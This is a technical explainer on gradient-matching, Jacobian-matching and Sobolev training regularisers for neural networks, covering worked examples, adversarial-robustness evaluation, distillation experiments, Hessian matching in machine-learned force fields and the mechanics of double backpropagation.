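# Gradient-matching and Jacobian-matching regularisers in neural network training: what they enforce and what they cost

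## What is an input gradient, and what does it mean to match one?

A gradient-matching regulariser is an extra term in a neural network's training objective. Ordinary training penalises the difference between the network's outputs and the correct answers. The extra term penalises the difference between a target slope and the network's own slope, which is the rate at which its outputs, or its error, change when the input changes slightly. Matching the slopes of every output at once is called Jacobian matching. If the target slope is zero, the term only shrinks the slopes and is called a gradient-norm penalty.

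The zero-target version came first. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun penalised input slopes in 1992, and contractive autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code, later applied a similar penalty to the code. In *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) still described matching a target function's true derivatives as barely explored for deep networks. New variants are still appearing, such as *DREG* (2026), which penalises derivatives layer by layer. People use these objectives to copy a function from fewer examples and to make a network harder to fool.

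### Gradients, logits and the Jacobian

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss function measures the network's error on one example as a single number, and backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, works backwards through the network to compute the derivative of that number with respect to each weight. Continuing the same backward pass to the input gives the input gradient, which contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each component of the input, with the weights held fixed.

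A classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, sorts each picture into one of ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so the network receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input numbers. It turns them into ten scores, called logits, and the softmax function turns the logits into ten probabilities that sum to one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class.

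The input gradient of the loss is then a vector of 3,072 entries, one per pixel and channel. An entry of 0.2 means that the loss rises by about 0.2 per unit of increase in that colour value. Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, read this vector loosely as a map of the pixels that matter to the prediction. The input gradient of a single output, say the logit for "cat", also has 3,072 entries. The Jacobian stacks the gradients of all ten outputs, one per row, and so has 10 rows, 3,072 columns and 30,720 entries. Its size depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, made use of this to compare networks of different architecture, whose weights one could not compare directly. (They write the matrix on its side, with one column per output.)

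The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of the logits' Jacobian. Write zᵢ for the logit of class i, pᵢ for its probability and y for the correct class. Then, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set it out in slightly different form:

∇L = p₁∇z₁ + p₂∇z₂ + … + p₁₀∇z₁₀ − ∇z_y

Here ∇ is the derivative with respect to the whole input. Adding the same function g(x) to all ten logits leaves every probability unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. However, it shifts each logit's gradient by ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function. The shift cancels in the loss gradient because the probabilities sum to one. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, concluded that an individual logit's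 gradient need not carry any information about how the classifier decides. A training term that matches one logit's gradient therefore constrains, among other things, a component with no effect on the predictions, which a term on the loss gradient avoids.

### What the gradient predicts

The reason to care about these slopes is the first-order Taylor expansion. For one output f and a small change Δ to the input,

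f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · Δ

where the dot means: multiply each component of the change by the matching entry of the gradient, and add up the products. If the "cat" logit is 2.0 and its gradient has an entry of 0.5 for some red value, then raising that value by 0.02 should raise the logit to about 2.01. The error in this prediction shrinks with the square of the size of the change. For piecewise-linear networks, such as those built from the ReLU activation (which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged), the prediction is exact as long as the change crosses no kink.

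Two networks that have the same output and input gradient at x will also nearly agree at points close to x. How close the points must be depends on the networks' curvature, the rate at which their gradients change. Matching the gradients at x alone does not control curvature.

### The general objective

Nearly all the methods in this family fit one template. For each training example x with label y, and weights θ, training minimises

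task loss(x, y; θ) + λ · D( G(x; θ), T(x) )

G is the network's input gradient (or its Jacobian), T is the target gradient, D is a distance measure, and λ sets the weight of gradient matching relative to the task. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. Czarnecki and colleagues wrote a broader version, with a separate term for each higher order of derivative, and called it Sobolev training after Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values. Most work uses only first derivatives. Updating the weights requires differentiating D, which already contains a derivative, so training needs a second backward pass through the first (double backpropagation).

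Dataset condensation and some domain-generalisation methods also use the term "gradient matching", but they match gradients with respect to the weights rather than the input. *Distilled Datamodel with Reverse Gradient Matching* (2024) describes dataset condensation, and *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) proposes one of the domain-generalisation methods.

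The target T most often comes from a teacher, which is an already trained network. The teacher's weights stay frozen while a second network, the student, trains to imitate it, and one backward pass through the teacher produces T for each image. Chan and colleagues used a teacher that resists manipulated images, replaced and retrained its last layer for the new task, and matched the student's loss gradients to the teacher's.

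The target can also come from a function whose derivatives one can compute or observe. Czarnecki and colleagues used such targets to fit networks to standard test functions from optimisation research. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) applies the idea to dynamical systems, with a trajectory loss plus λ times a regularising term. One such term compares the model's Jacobian with the true system's only along the direction in which the true system is moving at each point, so it does not constrain the other directions. Such derivatives are scarce outside scientific problems. A photograph of a cat, for example, has a label but no known derivative, and *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) calls ground-truth derivatives a luxury in general vision and language tasks.

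A third possibility is a pattern that the designer chooses. An early method, Tangent Prop, built in invariances by hand. For instance, the output should not change when a digit rotates slightly, so the slope along that direction should be zero. Others have trained networks to have input gradients that resemble the input image. The designer may also choose zero everywhere. T then vanishes from the formula, and with a squared distance the regulariser is the squared length of the gradient. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, distinguishes penalties on the loss gradient, on the gradient of one output, and on the whole Jacobian. The last is the sum of the single-output penalties over all the outputs.

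D is usually the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between entries, which depends on both the direction and the length of the gradients. To handle networks whose gradients differ greatly in size, Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) divide each gradient by its length before taking the squared distance. The result equals 2 − 2cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two gradients, so it depends only on direction. This normalised distance cannot be used with a zero target, because a zero vector has no direction.

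Chan and colleagues added a learned distance. A second network, the discriminator, receives an input gradient and outputs the probability that it came from the teacher rather than the student. The discriminator is trained to tell the two apart, while the student is trained to make that difficult. This requires the student's gradients to resemble the teacher's without matching them entry by entry. Their full objective includes both the discriminator term and the squared distance, each with its own λ.

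### A worked example

A case with two inputs and no curvature shows what the matching term does and does not teach. Let the student be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, starting from w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = 0, which makes it x₁ + x₂. Let the teacher be 3x₁ + 5. The gradient of a linear function is the list of its slopes, the same at every point: (1, 1) for the student and (3, 0) for the teacher. With squared distance the matching term is

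(1 − 3)² + (1 − 0)² = 4 + 1 = 5

The gradient-matching term's derivative is −4 with respect to w₁, 2 with respect to w₂, and 0 with respect to b. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the slopes to (1.4, 0.8) and reduces the term from 5 to 3.2. Further steps bring the slopes to (3, 0) and the term to zero. The student is then 3x₁, which is wrong by 5 at every input. Gradient matching cannot correct this error, because changing b does not change the slopes. The task loss has to correct it, and a single correct output value is enough to do so.

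If the target is zero instead of the teacher's gradient, the term becomes a gradient-norm penalty. It starts at 1² + 1² = 2 and is smallest at slopes (0, 0), where the student outputs the same number for every input. With the cosine distance and the original teacher, the term starts at about 0.59 and reaches zero at any slopes (a, 0) with a > 0, so 0.1x₁ and 300x₁ both match perfectly.

The difference between the two kinds of target is clearer once the task loss is included. Suppose the labels come from the teacher, the task loss is the squared error, and x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The average task loss is then (w₁ − 3)² + w₂² + (b − 5)². Adding the matching term leaves the best solution at 3x₁ + 5 for any λ. Adding the gradient-norm penalty instead, with λ = 1, moves it to 1.5x₁ + 5, which has half the correct slope. A zero target works against the task whenever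 the true function has any slope. Czarnecki and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe their method as aiming to reproduce the smoothness or roughness of the original function, not to find the simplest model.

That advantage holds only if the target gradient is correct. If the labels follow 2x₁ + 5 but the teacher's slope is still 3, the matching term with λ = 1 shifts the student to 2.5x₁ + 5.

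### Adversarial examples and how to measure robustness

Much of the evidence on these objectives comes from research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that the network assigns to a different class from a nearby input it classifies correctly, where the difference between the two inputs is within a stated limit. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255, a change people barely notice. The network can still react strongly. By the Taylor expansion, if the entries of a logit's gradient have an average size of 0.05, moving all 3,072 values by 8/255, each in the harmful direction, shifts that logit by about 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.05, or 4.8. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack and limit.

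The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the input gradient of the loss, moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that leaves the permitted range, and repeats. PGD-20 does this 20 times. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that runs from many random starting points reached very similar losses, and argued that a network that withstands PGD should withstand other gradient-based attacks.

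The same group framed adversarial training as a nested problem of finding the weights that minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of each input. In practice, PGD generates new adversarial examples at every training step, and the weights are updated on those. An input-gradient penalty is a first-order approximation to adversarial training. The US standards agency, in NIST (2025), counts adversarial training among the few defences that have held up, but notes that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on a public leaderboard at the 8/255 limit with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and found that their clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower. The most robust model on the leaderboard reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images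 and 75.28% under attack.

That last figure comes from AutoAttack, the usual test. Croce and Hein assembled it from four attacks that need no hand-tuning: two versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, a third gradient-based attack, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models and in almost every case got lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

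Gradient masking usually causes such drops. Adversarial examples exist, but the network's gradients do not lead an attack to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a defence of this kind as one that "does not have useful gradients". Masking can happen by accident. When the correct class has a probability very close to 1, the loss gradient given by the formula above is almost zero, and computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published model with this problem. Dividing its logits by a constant changed none of its decisions, but its measured robustness fell sharply.

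Any method that trains a network's input gradients changes what PGD relies on, so robustness figures for such a method deserve more suspicion than most. AutoAttack alone can also overstate robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined a defence that combines predictions from many noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept about 62% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 11%, on a sample of 100 images, under an attack designed around how it combines predictions.

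## What does matching a teacher's or a known function's derivatives enforce?

Sobolev training rewards a student network for agreeing with its target in both value and slope at each training input. For regression, Czarnecki and colleagues minimised the average over the training inputs of

(f(x) − m(x))² + |∇f(x) − ∇m(x)|²

where f is the target function, m is the student and |·| is the length of a vector. The weight λ is 1 here. A function of two inputs then supplies three numbers per training point, one value and two slopes, and a function of d inputs supplies d + 1.

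For a network with several outputs, computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output. Czarnecki and colleagues avoid this with random projections. At each training step they draw a random unit vector v with one entry per output, use its entries as weights to sum the student's outputs and, separately, the teacher's, and match the input gradients of the two sums. Each draw compares only one weighted sum of the Jacobians' rows, but the squared gap averaged over all draws equals the squared gap between the full Jacobians divided by the number of outputs. The student can therefore bring the average to zero only by matching every row.

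### Which derivatives a network can match

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that, for any function with continuous derivatives on a closed, bounded region, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and enough units can match both the values and the first derivatives as closely as desired. This holds even though the network's gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the kinks. The proof excludes the kinks themselves, where the derivative does not exist. It does not establish how many units are needed or whether training will find such a network.

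They also proved that if the target slopes g differ anywhere from the derivative of the target values f, there is a positive minimum error that no smooth function can beat when fitting both f and g. This is because if a sequence of smooth functions converges uniformly to f and their derivatives converge uniformly to g, then g must be the derivative of f. The limit matters when the values come from labels and the slopes come from a teacher that has learned a slightly different function.

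With a finite training set the conflict disappears, because for any values and gradients assigned to finitely many points, some ReLU network fits them all exactly. Zero derivative loss on the training data is therefore not evidence that the target slopes were right, or even consistent with the values.

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that matching derivatives reduces the data needed by counting how many points identify a function. A cubic polynomial has four coefficients, so identifying it takes four values, or two points if each comes with a slope. One value and one slope identify a bell curve, but two values may not, because two different bell curves can agree at two points. A linear function of d inputs needs d + 1 values, or one value and one gradient. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, which suggests that gradients could reduce the number of points needed by a factor of up to d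 + 1. They offer this only as intuition, because the pieces share weights and their boundaries move during training.

### Regression, Atari and synthetic gradients

In their regression experiments, Czarnecki and colleagues trained ReLU networks to fit seven two-input functions that optimisation researchers use as benchmarks. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units and were trained on 20, 100 or 10,000 points, then tested on 10,000 others. Sobolev training cut the test error substantially on six of the seven functions, often by orders of magnitude. The advantage was largest with few training points but remained with 10,000.

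The exception was Ackley's function, which was included to expose a weakness of Sobolev training. Its surface is bumpy, so the slope at one point predicts the function only over a small part of a bump. Ordinary regression did better until there were enough points for Sobolev training to overtake it.

For distillation they recorded 100,000 frames of play from each of three agents, trained on the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. A smaller network then learned to reproduce each agent's action probabilities. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, plus a weighted term that matched projected derivatives of the log-probabilities. On episodes not used in training, the students trained with derivatives matched the agents more closely than those trained without, especially when they had seen only a small share of the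 frames. The improvement was small on Pong, where the agent's choice does not matter until the ball comes near. These tests measured agreement with the agent, and a closer copy does not necessarily score more points.

The last experiment reversed the roles, with the derivative as the thing wanted. Synthetic gradients let the parts of a network train without waiting for a full backward pass. A small module looks at a layer's activations and predicts the final loss, and the derivative of that prediction serves as the training signal for the layers below. The module can learn from the true loss, from the true gradient, or from both. Czarnecki and colleagues reported these test accuracies, in per cent:

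| What the module learns from | CIFAR-10, 3 modules | ImageNet, 1 module | ImageNet, 3 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module, no signal to lower layers | 54.5 | 54.0 | 18.7 |
| True gradient only | 88.5 | 57.9 | 28.3 |
| True loss only | 93.2 | 71.7 | 65.7 |
| Both (Sobolev training) | 93.5 | 72.0 | 66.5 |
| Ordinary backpropagation instead | 94.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

Learning from both loss values and gradients was best in every column, but most of the benefit came from the loss values, and adding the gradient gained only 0.3 to 0.8 points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the modules did badly when they learned from gradients alone, much as the linear student learned the right slopes but was still wrong by 5 everywhere.

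### Jacobian matching as distillation with noisy inputs

In 2018 Srinivas and Fleuret connected Jacobian matching to training on noisy inputs. Adding a little random noise to each training input and training the student to reproduce the teacher's output on the same noisy input is, on average, almost the same as matching outputs and Jacobians at the original input.

The derivation takes a few lines. Take one output, and let D(x) be the teacher's output minus the student's. Let the noise ξ have independent Gaussian components with mean 0 and variance s². The Taylor expansion, carried one order further than in the previous section, is

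D(x + ξ) ≈ D + ∇D · ξ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ ξᵢ ξⱼ

where D, its gradient ∇D and its matrix of second derivatives H are all taken at x. Now square this and average over the noise. Terms with an odd number of noise factors average to zero. The square of ∇D · ξ averages to s²|∇D|². The product of D with the second-derivative term, which appears twice in the square, averages to s² times D times the sum of the diagonal entries of H. The result is

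average of D(x + ξ)² = D² + s²|∇D|² + s² D Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ + terms of order s⁴

The D² term is ordinary distillation. Since ∇D is the teacher's gradient minus the student's, s²|∇D|² is gradient matching with λ = s², and summing over the outputs turns it into Jacobian matching. The remaining term at order s² depends on curvature. Srinivas and Fleuret omit it because they expanded only to first order.

The curvature term vanishes where the student's output equals the teacher's, since D is zero there, and where the diagonal second derivatives of D add up to zero, in particular where D is linear around x. Srinivas and Fleuret say that the error is exactly zero for piecewise-linear networks, but that holds only if the noise is too small to cross a kink of either network, and Gaussian noise is unbounded. Over a whole dataset, the kinks again produce an error of order s², because the share of inputs close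 enough to a kink for the noise to cross it is proportional to s, and the kink shifts the average output at each of those inputs by an amount also proportional to s.

Suppose, in one dimension, that the teacher is x², the student is x, and s² = 0.01. At x = 1 the outputs agree, so D = 0, and the slopes are 2 and 1. The formula gives 0 + 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. The exact average is s² + 3s⁴ = 0.0103, so Jacobian matching accounts for nearly all of it. At x = 2, D is 2, the slope gap is 3 and the second derivative of D is 2. Output and Jacobian matching give 4 + 0.09 = 4.09, the curvature term adds 0.04, and the exact average is 4.1303. Leaving out the curvature term therefore misses almost a third of the noise's effect at x = 2.

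The noise view also explains the zero-target penalty. If a fixed label replaces the teacher, the desired output stays the same when noise moves the input, so the implied target slope is zero. The formula then contains the gradient-norm penalty s²|∇S|², where S is the student. Adding noise to the inputs therefore pulls a network towards the teacher's slopes if the teacher relabels each noisy input, and towards flatness if the original labels stay.

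When Srinivas and Fleuret did the same calculation with cross-entropy instead of squared error, they got a matching term divided by the student's probabilities, which becomes unstable when those probabilities are small. They found squared error easier to tune and more accurate, and used it for distillation.

### Distillation, noise and transfer experiments

Their distillation test used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. A nine-layer teacher trained on all the data reached 64.78% test accuracy. A four-layer student then trained on subsets of it. To save computation, Srinivas and Fleuret matched only one row of the Jacobian, the one for the correct class. The student's test accuracy, in per cent, was:

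| Training images per class | Labels only | Labels and teacher's outputs | Labels, outputs and Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.69 | 12.13 | 13.78 |
| 5 | 13.90 | 26.97 | 33.39 |
| 10 | 20.03 | 33.92 | 39.55 |
| 50 | 37.60 | 46.47 | 49.49 |
| 100 | 44.92 | 50.92 | 52.43 |
| 500 (all) | 54.28 | 56.65 | 54.57 |

The Jacobian term helped most with five or ten images per class, where it added about six points. With all the data, it subtracted about two. A plausible reason is that a four-layer student cannot reproduce a nine-layer teacher's function exactly, so once it has enough outputs to learn from, matching the derivatives makes it match the outputs less well. With few images, the derivatives provide information that the student cannot get otherwise.

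A separate experiment tested the zero target by training nine-layer networks on CIFAR-100 with penalties of different strengths on the Jacobian's size, then adding Gaussian noise to the test images. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 64.78% on clean images to 17.69% at the highest noise level. With the strongest penalty, accuracy started lower, at 61.37%, but fell only to 44.96%. Weight decay and dropout did slightly worse under that noise than no regulariser. These figures don't measure robustness to adversarial examples, because random noise is a much weaker test than an attack.

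In the transfer experiment, the teacher was trained on ImageNet, and a student with a different architecture learned to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene from about 6,000 images. When Srinivas and Fleuret tried to match the Jacobians of the output layer, the optimiser could not reduce the Jacobian loss at all. They suspected that the second-order gradients needed for the update nearly vanish as they pass through a deep network.

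They instead matched the input gradient of the strongest point in an attention map, which records how strongly an intermediate layer responds at each position in the image. Matching the shallowest pair of layers reduced the Jacobian loss by about 26% during training, and matching the deepest pair reduced it by about 1%. Adding the term to a student that already matched outputs and attention maps raised accuracy from 16.53% to 18.02% with five images per class, and from 67.24% to 67.31% with the full set. Starting the student from ImageNet-trained weights gave an accuracy of 71.42%.

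Adding a matching term to the loss does not guarantee a match. Even in the best of these cases, about three quarters of the Jacobian gap remained, so a small gain in accuracy may be due to a poor match as much as to a limited benefit from matching.

### What the objective leaves free

Even a perfect match guarantees agreement only at the training inputs. Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers on a line, and the student agrees with its teacher everywhere. Adding 5 sin²(πx) to the student leaves the value loss and the derivative loss at zero, because this function and its slope are zero at every whole number. But the student is then wrong by 5 halfway between neighbouring training points.

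Matching the slope as well as the value at a training point constrains the network farther from that point. If only the values agree at x, the error at a distance r can grow in proportion to r. If the slopes agree too, the error is at most ½Cr², where C is the largest difference in curvature between the two functions over that distance. C is large for Ackley's function, which is consistent with the poor results on it when there are few training points.

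Matching projections of the Jacobian leaves a further gap, because each projection constrains only one combination of outputs. If the random vector changes at every step, the penalty eventually covers every combination, although a short training run may cover only a few for each image. By contrast, always matching the correct-class row on CIFAR-100 leaves the other 99 rows of the Jacobian at that image unconstrained, and those rows also determine which changes to the image would switch the prediction.

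### Does training reach the match, and does it get there faster?

Cocola and Hand (2020), in *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved under strong assumptions that gradient descent finds a network matching the target values and derivatives at the training inputs. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with random initial weights, and only the hidden weights change. Each training input has length 1 and comes with a value and k directional derivatives, which are slopes along k chosen perpendicular directions. Training follows gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability the combined squared error in values and slopes shrinks exponentially to zero.

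No two inputs may be identical or exactly opposite, and each input's chosen directions must be nearly perpendicular to it. The second condition is needed because, in a ReLU network without bias terms, the slope along a unit-length input x always equals the output at x, so the network cannot fit independent targets for both. With bias terms, the inputs only have to be distinct.

The network width sufficient for Cocola and Hand's theorem grows with the sixth power of the number of training points n and inversely with the fourth power of a quantity that may be as small as a constant divided by n². In the worst case, the sufficient width therefore grows at least as fast as n¹⁴, though Cocola and Hand expect that sharper techniques would reduce this. The theorem covers only the training error, not how the network behaves on new inputs.

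*On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves that, for any fixed network size, some ReLU network minimises the Sobolev loss taken over a whole region instead of a finite set of points, though training may not reach it.

Other work has studied whether matching derivatives speeds up training, and a linear example shows why it might. Suppose teacher and student are both linear functions of two independent inputs with mean zero, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 0.01. An error in the weight on the second input barely affects the value loss, because that input barely varies. Under gradient flow on half the squared error, the error in that weight decays like e^(−0.01t), a hundred times more slowly than the other. The derivative loss compares the weights directly, regardless of how much the inputs vary. Adding it with weight 1 changes the decay rates from 1 and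 0.01 to 2 and 1.01. The problem is then better conditioned, meaning that no direction is much slower than the rest.

*Sobolev Training for Operator Learning* (2024) proves that derivative matching speeds up convergence when a single ReLU unit learns to copy another, because the derivative loss never pushes the student's weights away from the target's. *Sobolev acceleration for neural networks* (2025) extends the theory to shallow ReLU networks that learn from a teacher on Gaussian inputs, and gives exact formulas for the average gradients and the conditioning. It also reports faster convergence in experiments with modern deep networks. The speedup in these proofs is in training time, but each step with a derivative term takes more computation.

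Faster training need not improve predictions. In *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated the test error of a simplified network whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so only the output weights are trained. They let the numbers of inputs, training points and trainable weights grow together, and supplied the slopes along k random directions at each training point. Parts of the calculation use a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, which they checked against simulations.

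Slopes helped mainly when the network had few weights relative to the data. When it had many more weights than data, slopes did not improve the best achievable prediction of the function. In some settings they made it worse, and in some they even worsened the prediction of the slopes themselves. The main cause is a peak in test error that occurs when a model has just enough weights to fit its data exactly. Each slope counts as an additional data point, so with n data points and k slopes at each, the peak moves from n weights to (k + 1)n, and a network that had been well past the peak may now be at it. When Fisher and colleagues assumed that a slope takes as much effort to obtain as a new value, collecting more values instead of slopes gave better predictions of the function.

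This only appears to contradict the regression results of Czarnecki and colleagues. They used functions of two inputs and networks that learned their own hidden features, whereas Fisher and colleagues studied many inputs and frozen features. Fisher and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the frozen features and to the random choice of directions. Their result shows that matching slopes does not always help, but it is weaker evidence about deep networks in which all layers are trained.

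### Force fields: where the true derivatives exist

Chemistry has a large supply of true derivatives, which photographs lack. The force on an atom is minus the derivative of the molecule's energy with respect to the atom's position. A machine-learned force field is a network that predicts the energy and forces from the positions of the atoms, replacing a far slower quantum-chemical calculation. In that calculation, the forces take roughly as much compute as the energy, so a molecule of N atoms comes with one energy and 3N force components. Rodriguez, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Hessian Learning*, describe training on both energies and forces as standard practice and cite work across many architectures in which it gave lower errors than training on energies alone. Training on both is Sobolev training when the network computes its forces by differentiating its own predicted energy.

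Distillation in this field can also match the Hessian of the energy, which is the matrix of its second derivatives, or equivalently minus the Jacobian of the forces. Its entries describe how the force on one atom changes when another atom moves. *Towards Fast, Specialized Machine Learning Force Fields* (Amin, Raja and Krishnapriyan, 2025) uses Hessian matching to compress large general-purpose models into small ones for a narrow class of molecules. The student trains on the true energies and forces, with an extra term that pulls its Hessian towards the teacher's. The method computes the teacher's Hessians once, stores them, and compares only a few randomly chosen rows at each training step. On one of the paper's datasets, a single row per molecule worked about as well as more, and required 1.6 to 2 times as much computation as training without distillation.

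In the following comparison, the teacher, MACE-OFF, has 4.7 million weights. The student GemNet-dT has 0.67 million and the student PaiNN has 1 million. The errors are average force errors on unseen molecules, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström. The speed-up is relative to the teacher at the same batch size.

| Molecules (training examples) | Student | Error without Hessians | Error with Hessians | Teacher's error | Speed-up |
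|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monomers (14,331) | GemNet-dT | 11.3 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 4.3× |
| Monomers (14,331) | PaiNN | 25.0 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 7.7× |
| Amino acids in water (805) | GemNet-dT | 22.4 | 11.6 | 19.4 | 11.7× |
| Amino acids in water (805) | PaiNN | 50.1 | 18.0 | 19.4 | 20.9× |
| Molecules with iodine (11,171) | GemNet-dT | 23.4 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 10.0× |
| Molecules with iodine (11,171) | PaiNN | 51.2 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 18.3× |

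The students are fast because they are small, and matching the Hessians makes them accurate. In four of the six rows, the student's forces are more accurate than the teacher's. Amin and colleagues suggest that a student can devote all its capacity to a narrow class of molecules, and it also trains on the true forces, so the teacher's errors do not limit its performance. An older distillation method, which trains the student to copy the teacher's internal features, gave much smaller improvements on these molecules and sometimes almost none.

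The Hessian term has to be weighted carefully. On the amino acids, raising its weight from 0 to 400 cut the validation force error from 22.4 to 12.3, but raising it to 1,000 increased the error to 13.7. A third student, GemNet-T, predicted forces better with Hessians on the monomers, but its energy error rose from 3.8 to 6.8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. Amin and colleagues think the heavily weighted Hessian term outweighed the energy term. On one large molecular complex, another student's force error rose from 8.4 to 9.9.

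Amin and colleagues also tried training on the teacher's forces. On the monomers, this raised GemNet-dT's error from 11.3 to 14.2, while training on the teacher's Hessians lowered it to 6.3. They attribute the Hessians' advantage to the richer information in second derivatives. The comparison is not quite even, because the teacher's forces replaced the true ones, while the Hessians were added to them.

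GemNet-T, unlike GemNet-dT, computes forces as the derivative of its energy, which guarantees that a simulated molecule neither gains nor loses energy. One of the teachers, JMP, predicts forces directly, without that guarantee, and its simulations drifted in energy. A GemNet-T student distilled from JMP stayed stable for the full 100-picosecond simulation. The limit that Czarnecki and colleagues proved also applies here. A true Hessian is symmetric, but the Jacobian of directly predicted forces need not be, so a student like GemNet-T can match at most the symmetric part. That is useful here because the antisymmetric part is physically wrong.

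In the same field, Rodriguez and colleagues measured how much error first-order matching leaves in the second derivatives (Hessians). They trained some networks on energies and forces and others on Hessians as well, using small molecules with a median of 14 atoms. The networks trained only on energies and forces had large Hessian errors, which training on full Hessians cut by 77 to 90%, depending on the test set. Full Hessian training also cut the force error by 48% on molecules distorted far from their resting shapes, but on ordinary test molecules the networks trained without Hessians had the lowest force error. This pattern is consistent with curvature governing how far a match extends beyond familiar shapes.

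They also tried matching the Hessian's product with a single vector instead of the full Hessian. The vector either selected one coordinate of one atom or mixed all the coordinates at random. When they drew a new vector for every batch, the two choices did not differ significantly, and both were about as accurate as full Hessian training. When each molecule kept the same vector throughout training, the random mixture gave Hessian errors 11 to 15% lower than the single coordinate. A fixed coordinate constrains only one column of a molecule's Hessian, while a fixed mixture involves every atom.

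A full matrix of second derivatives (a Hessian) takes much more computation than forces, so Hessian data are scarcer. *Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that training on just eight random rows of each molecule's Hessian gave more accurate predictions of how molecules vibrate. *Hessian-informed machine learning interatomic potential towards bridging theory and experiments* (2026) addresses the shortage by training first on many less accurate Hessians that take little computation, then gradually raising the weight of the few accurate ones.

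## What does double backpropagation compute, and how much does it cost?

In gradient matching, the weight updates depend on how the input gradient changes with each weight. Double backpropagation computes this by applying backpropagation to the backward pass.

Drucker and Le Cun introduced and named double backpropagation in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991). They wanted small changes in the picture of a character to leave the network's output nearly unchanged, so they added a term that depends on the Jacobian to the usual error. Drucker and Le Cun's journal article, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), derives the formulas only for a network with one hidden layer, according to Etmann, who worked out the rules for networks of any depth.

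### One training step

Suppose each of a network's L layers multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias to get z, and applies an activation function g, whose first and second derivatives are g′ and g″. A training step with a matching term on the loss gradient runs as follows.

1. The forward pass goes from the input to the output, computing z and g(z) at each layer. Training keeps these values.
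2. The backward pass goes from the output to the input. It starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, which for cross-entropy is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. At each layer it multiplies by the activation slopes g′(z), then by the transposed weight matrix. At the input it produces the input gradient G. The software records every operation, as it did in the forward pass.
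3. The matching term compares G with the target T. For the squared distance, its derivative with respect to G is 2(G − T), the residual.
4. Backpropagation goes through the recorded backward pass, starting from the residual. Since it reverses a pass that ended at the input, it runs from the input to the output, multiplying at each layer by the weight matrix and then by g′(z).
5. Backpropagation goes through the forward pass, from the output to the input. It carries the derivative of the task loss, as in ordinary training. At each activation it also picks up a contribution from the matching term, because step 2 used g′(z), and g′(z) depends on z.

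Etmann treats steps 1 and 2 as a single network of twice the depth, whose output is the input gradient. Steps 4 and 5 are then ordinary backpropagation through this longer network. He credits this view to Drucker and Le Cun. Each weight matrix occurs twice, once in each half, so its derivative is the sum of two contributions. The halves are also connected because every z in the first half determines a multiplier g′(z) in the second.

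Step 4 closely resembles a forward pass with the residual as input instead of the image and without the biases. It computes how fast each layer's values would change if the input moved in the direction of the residual.

### Why training never forms a Hessian

The full table of second derivatives holds the derivative of every entry of G with respect to every weight. For a CIFAR-10 network with 10 million weights, G has 3,072 entries, so the table would contain 30.7 billion numbers per image, or about 123 gigabytes at four bytes each.

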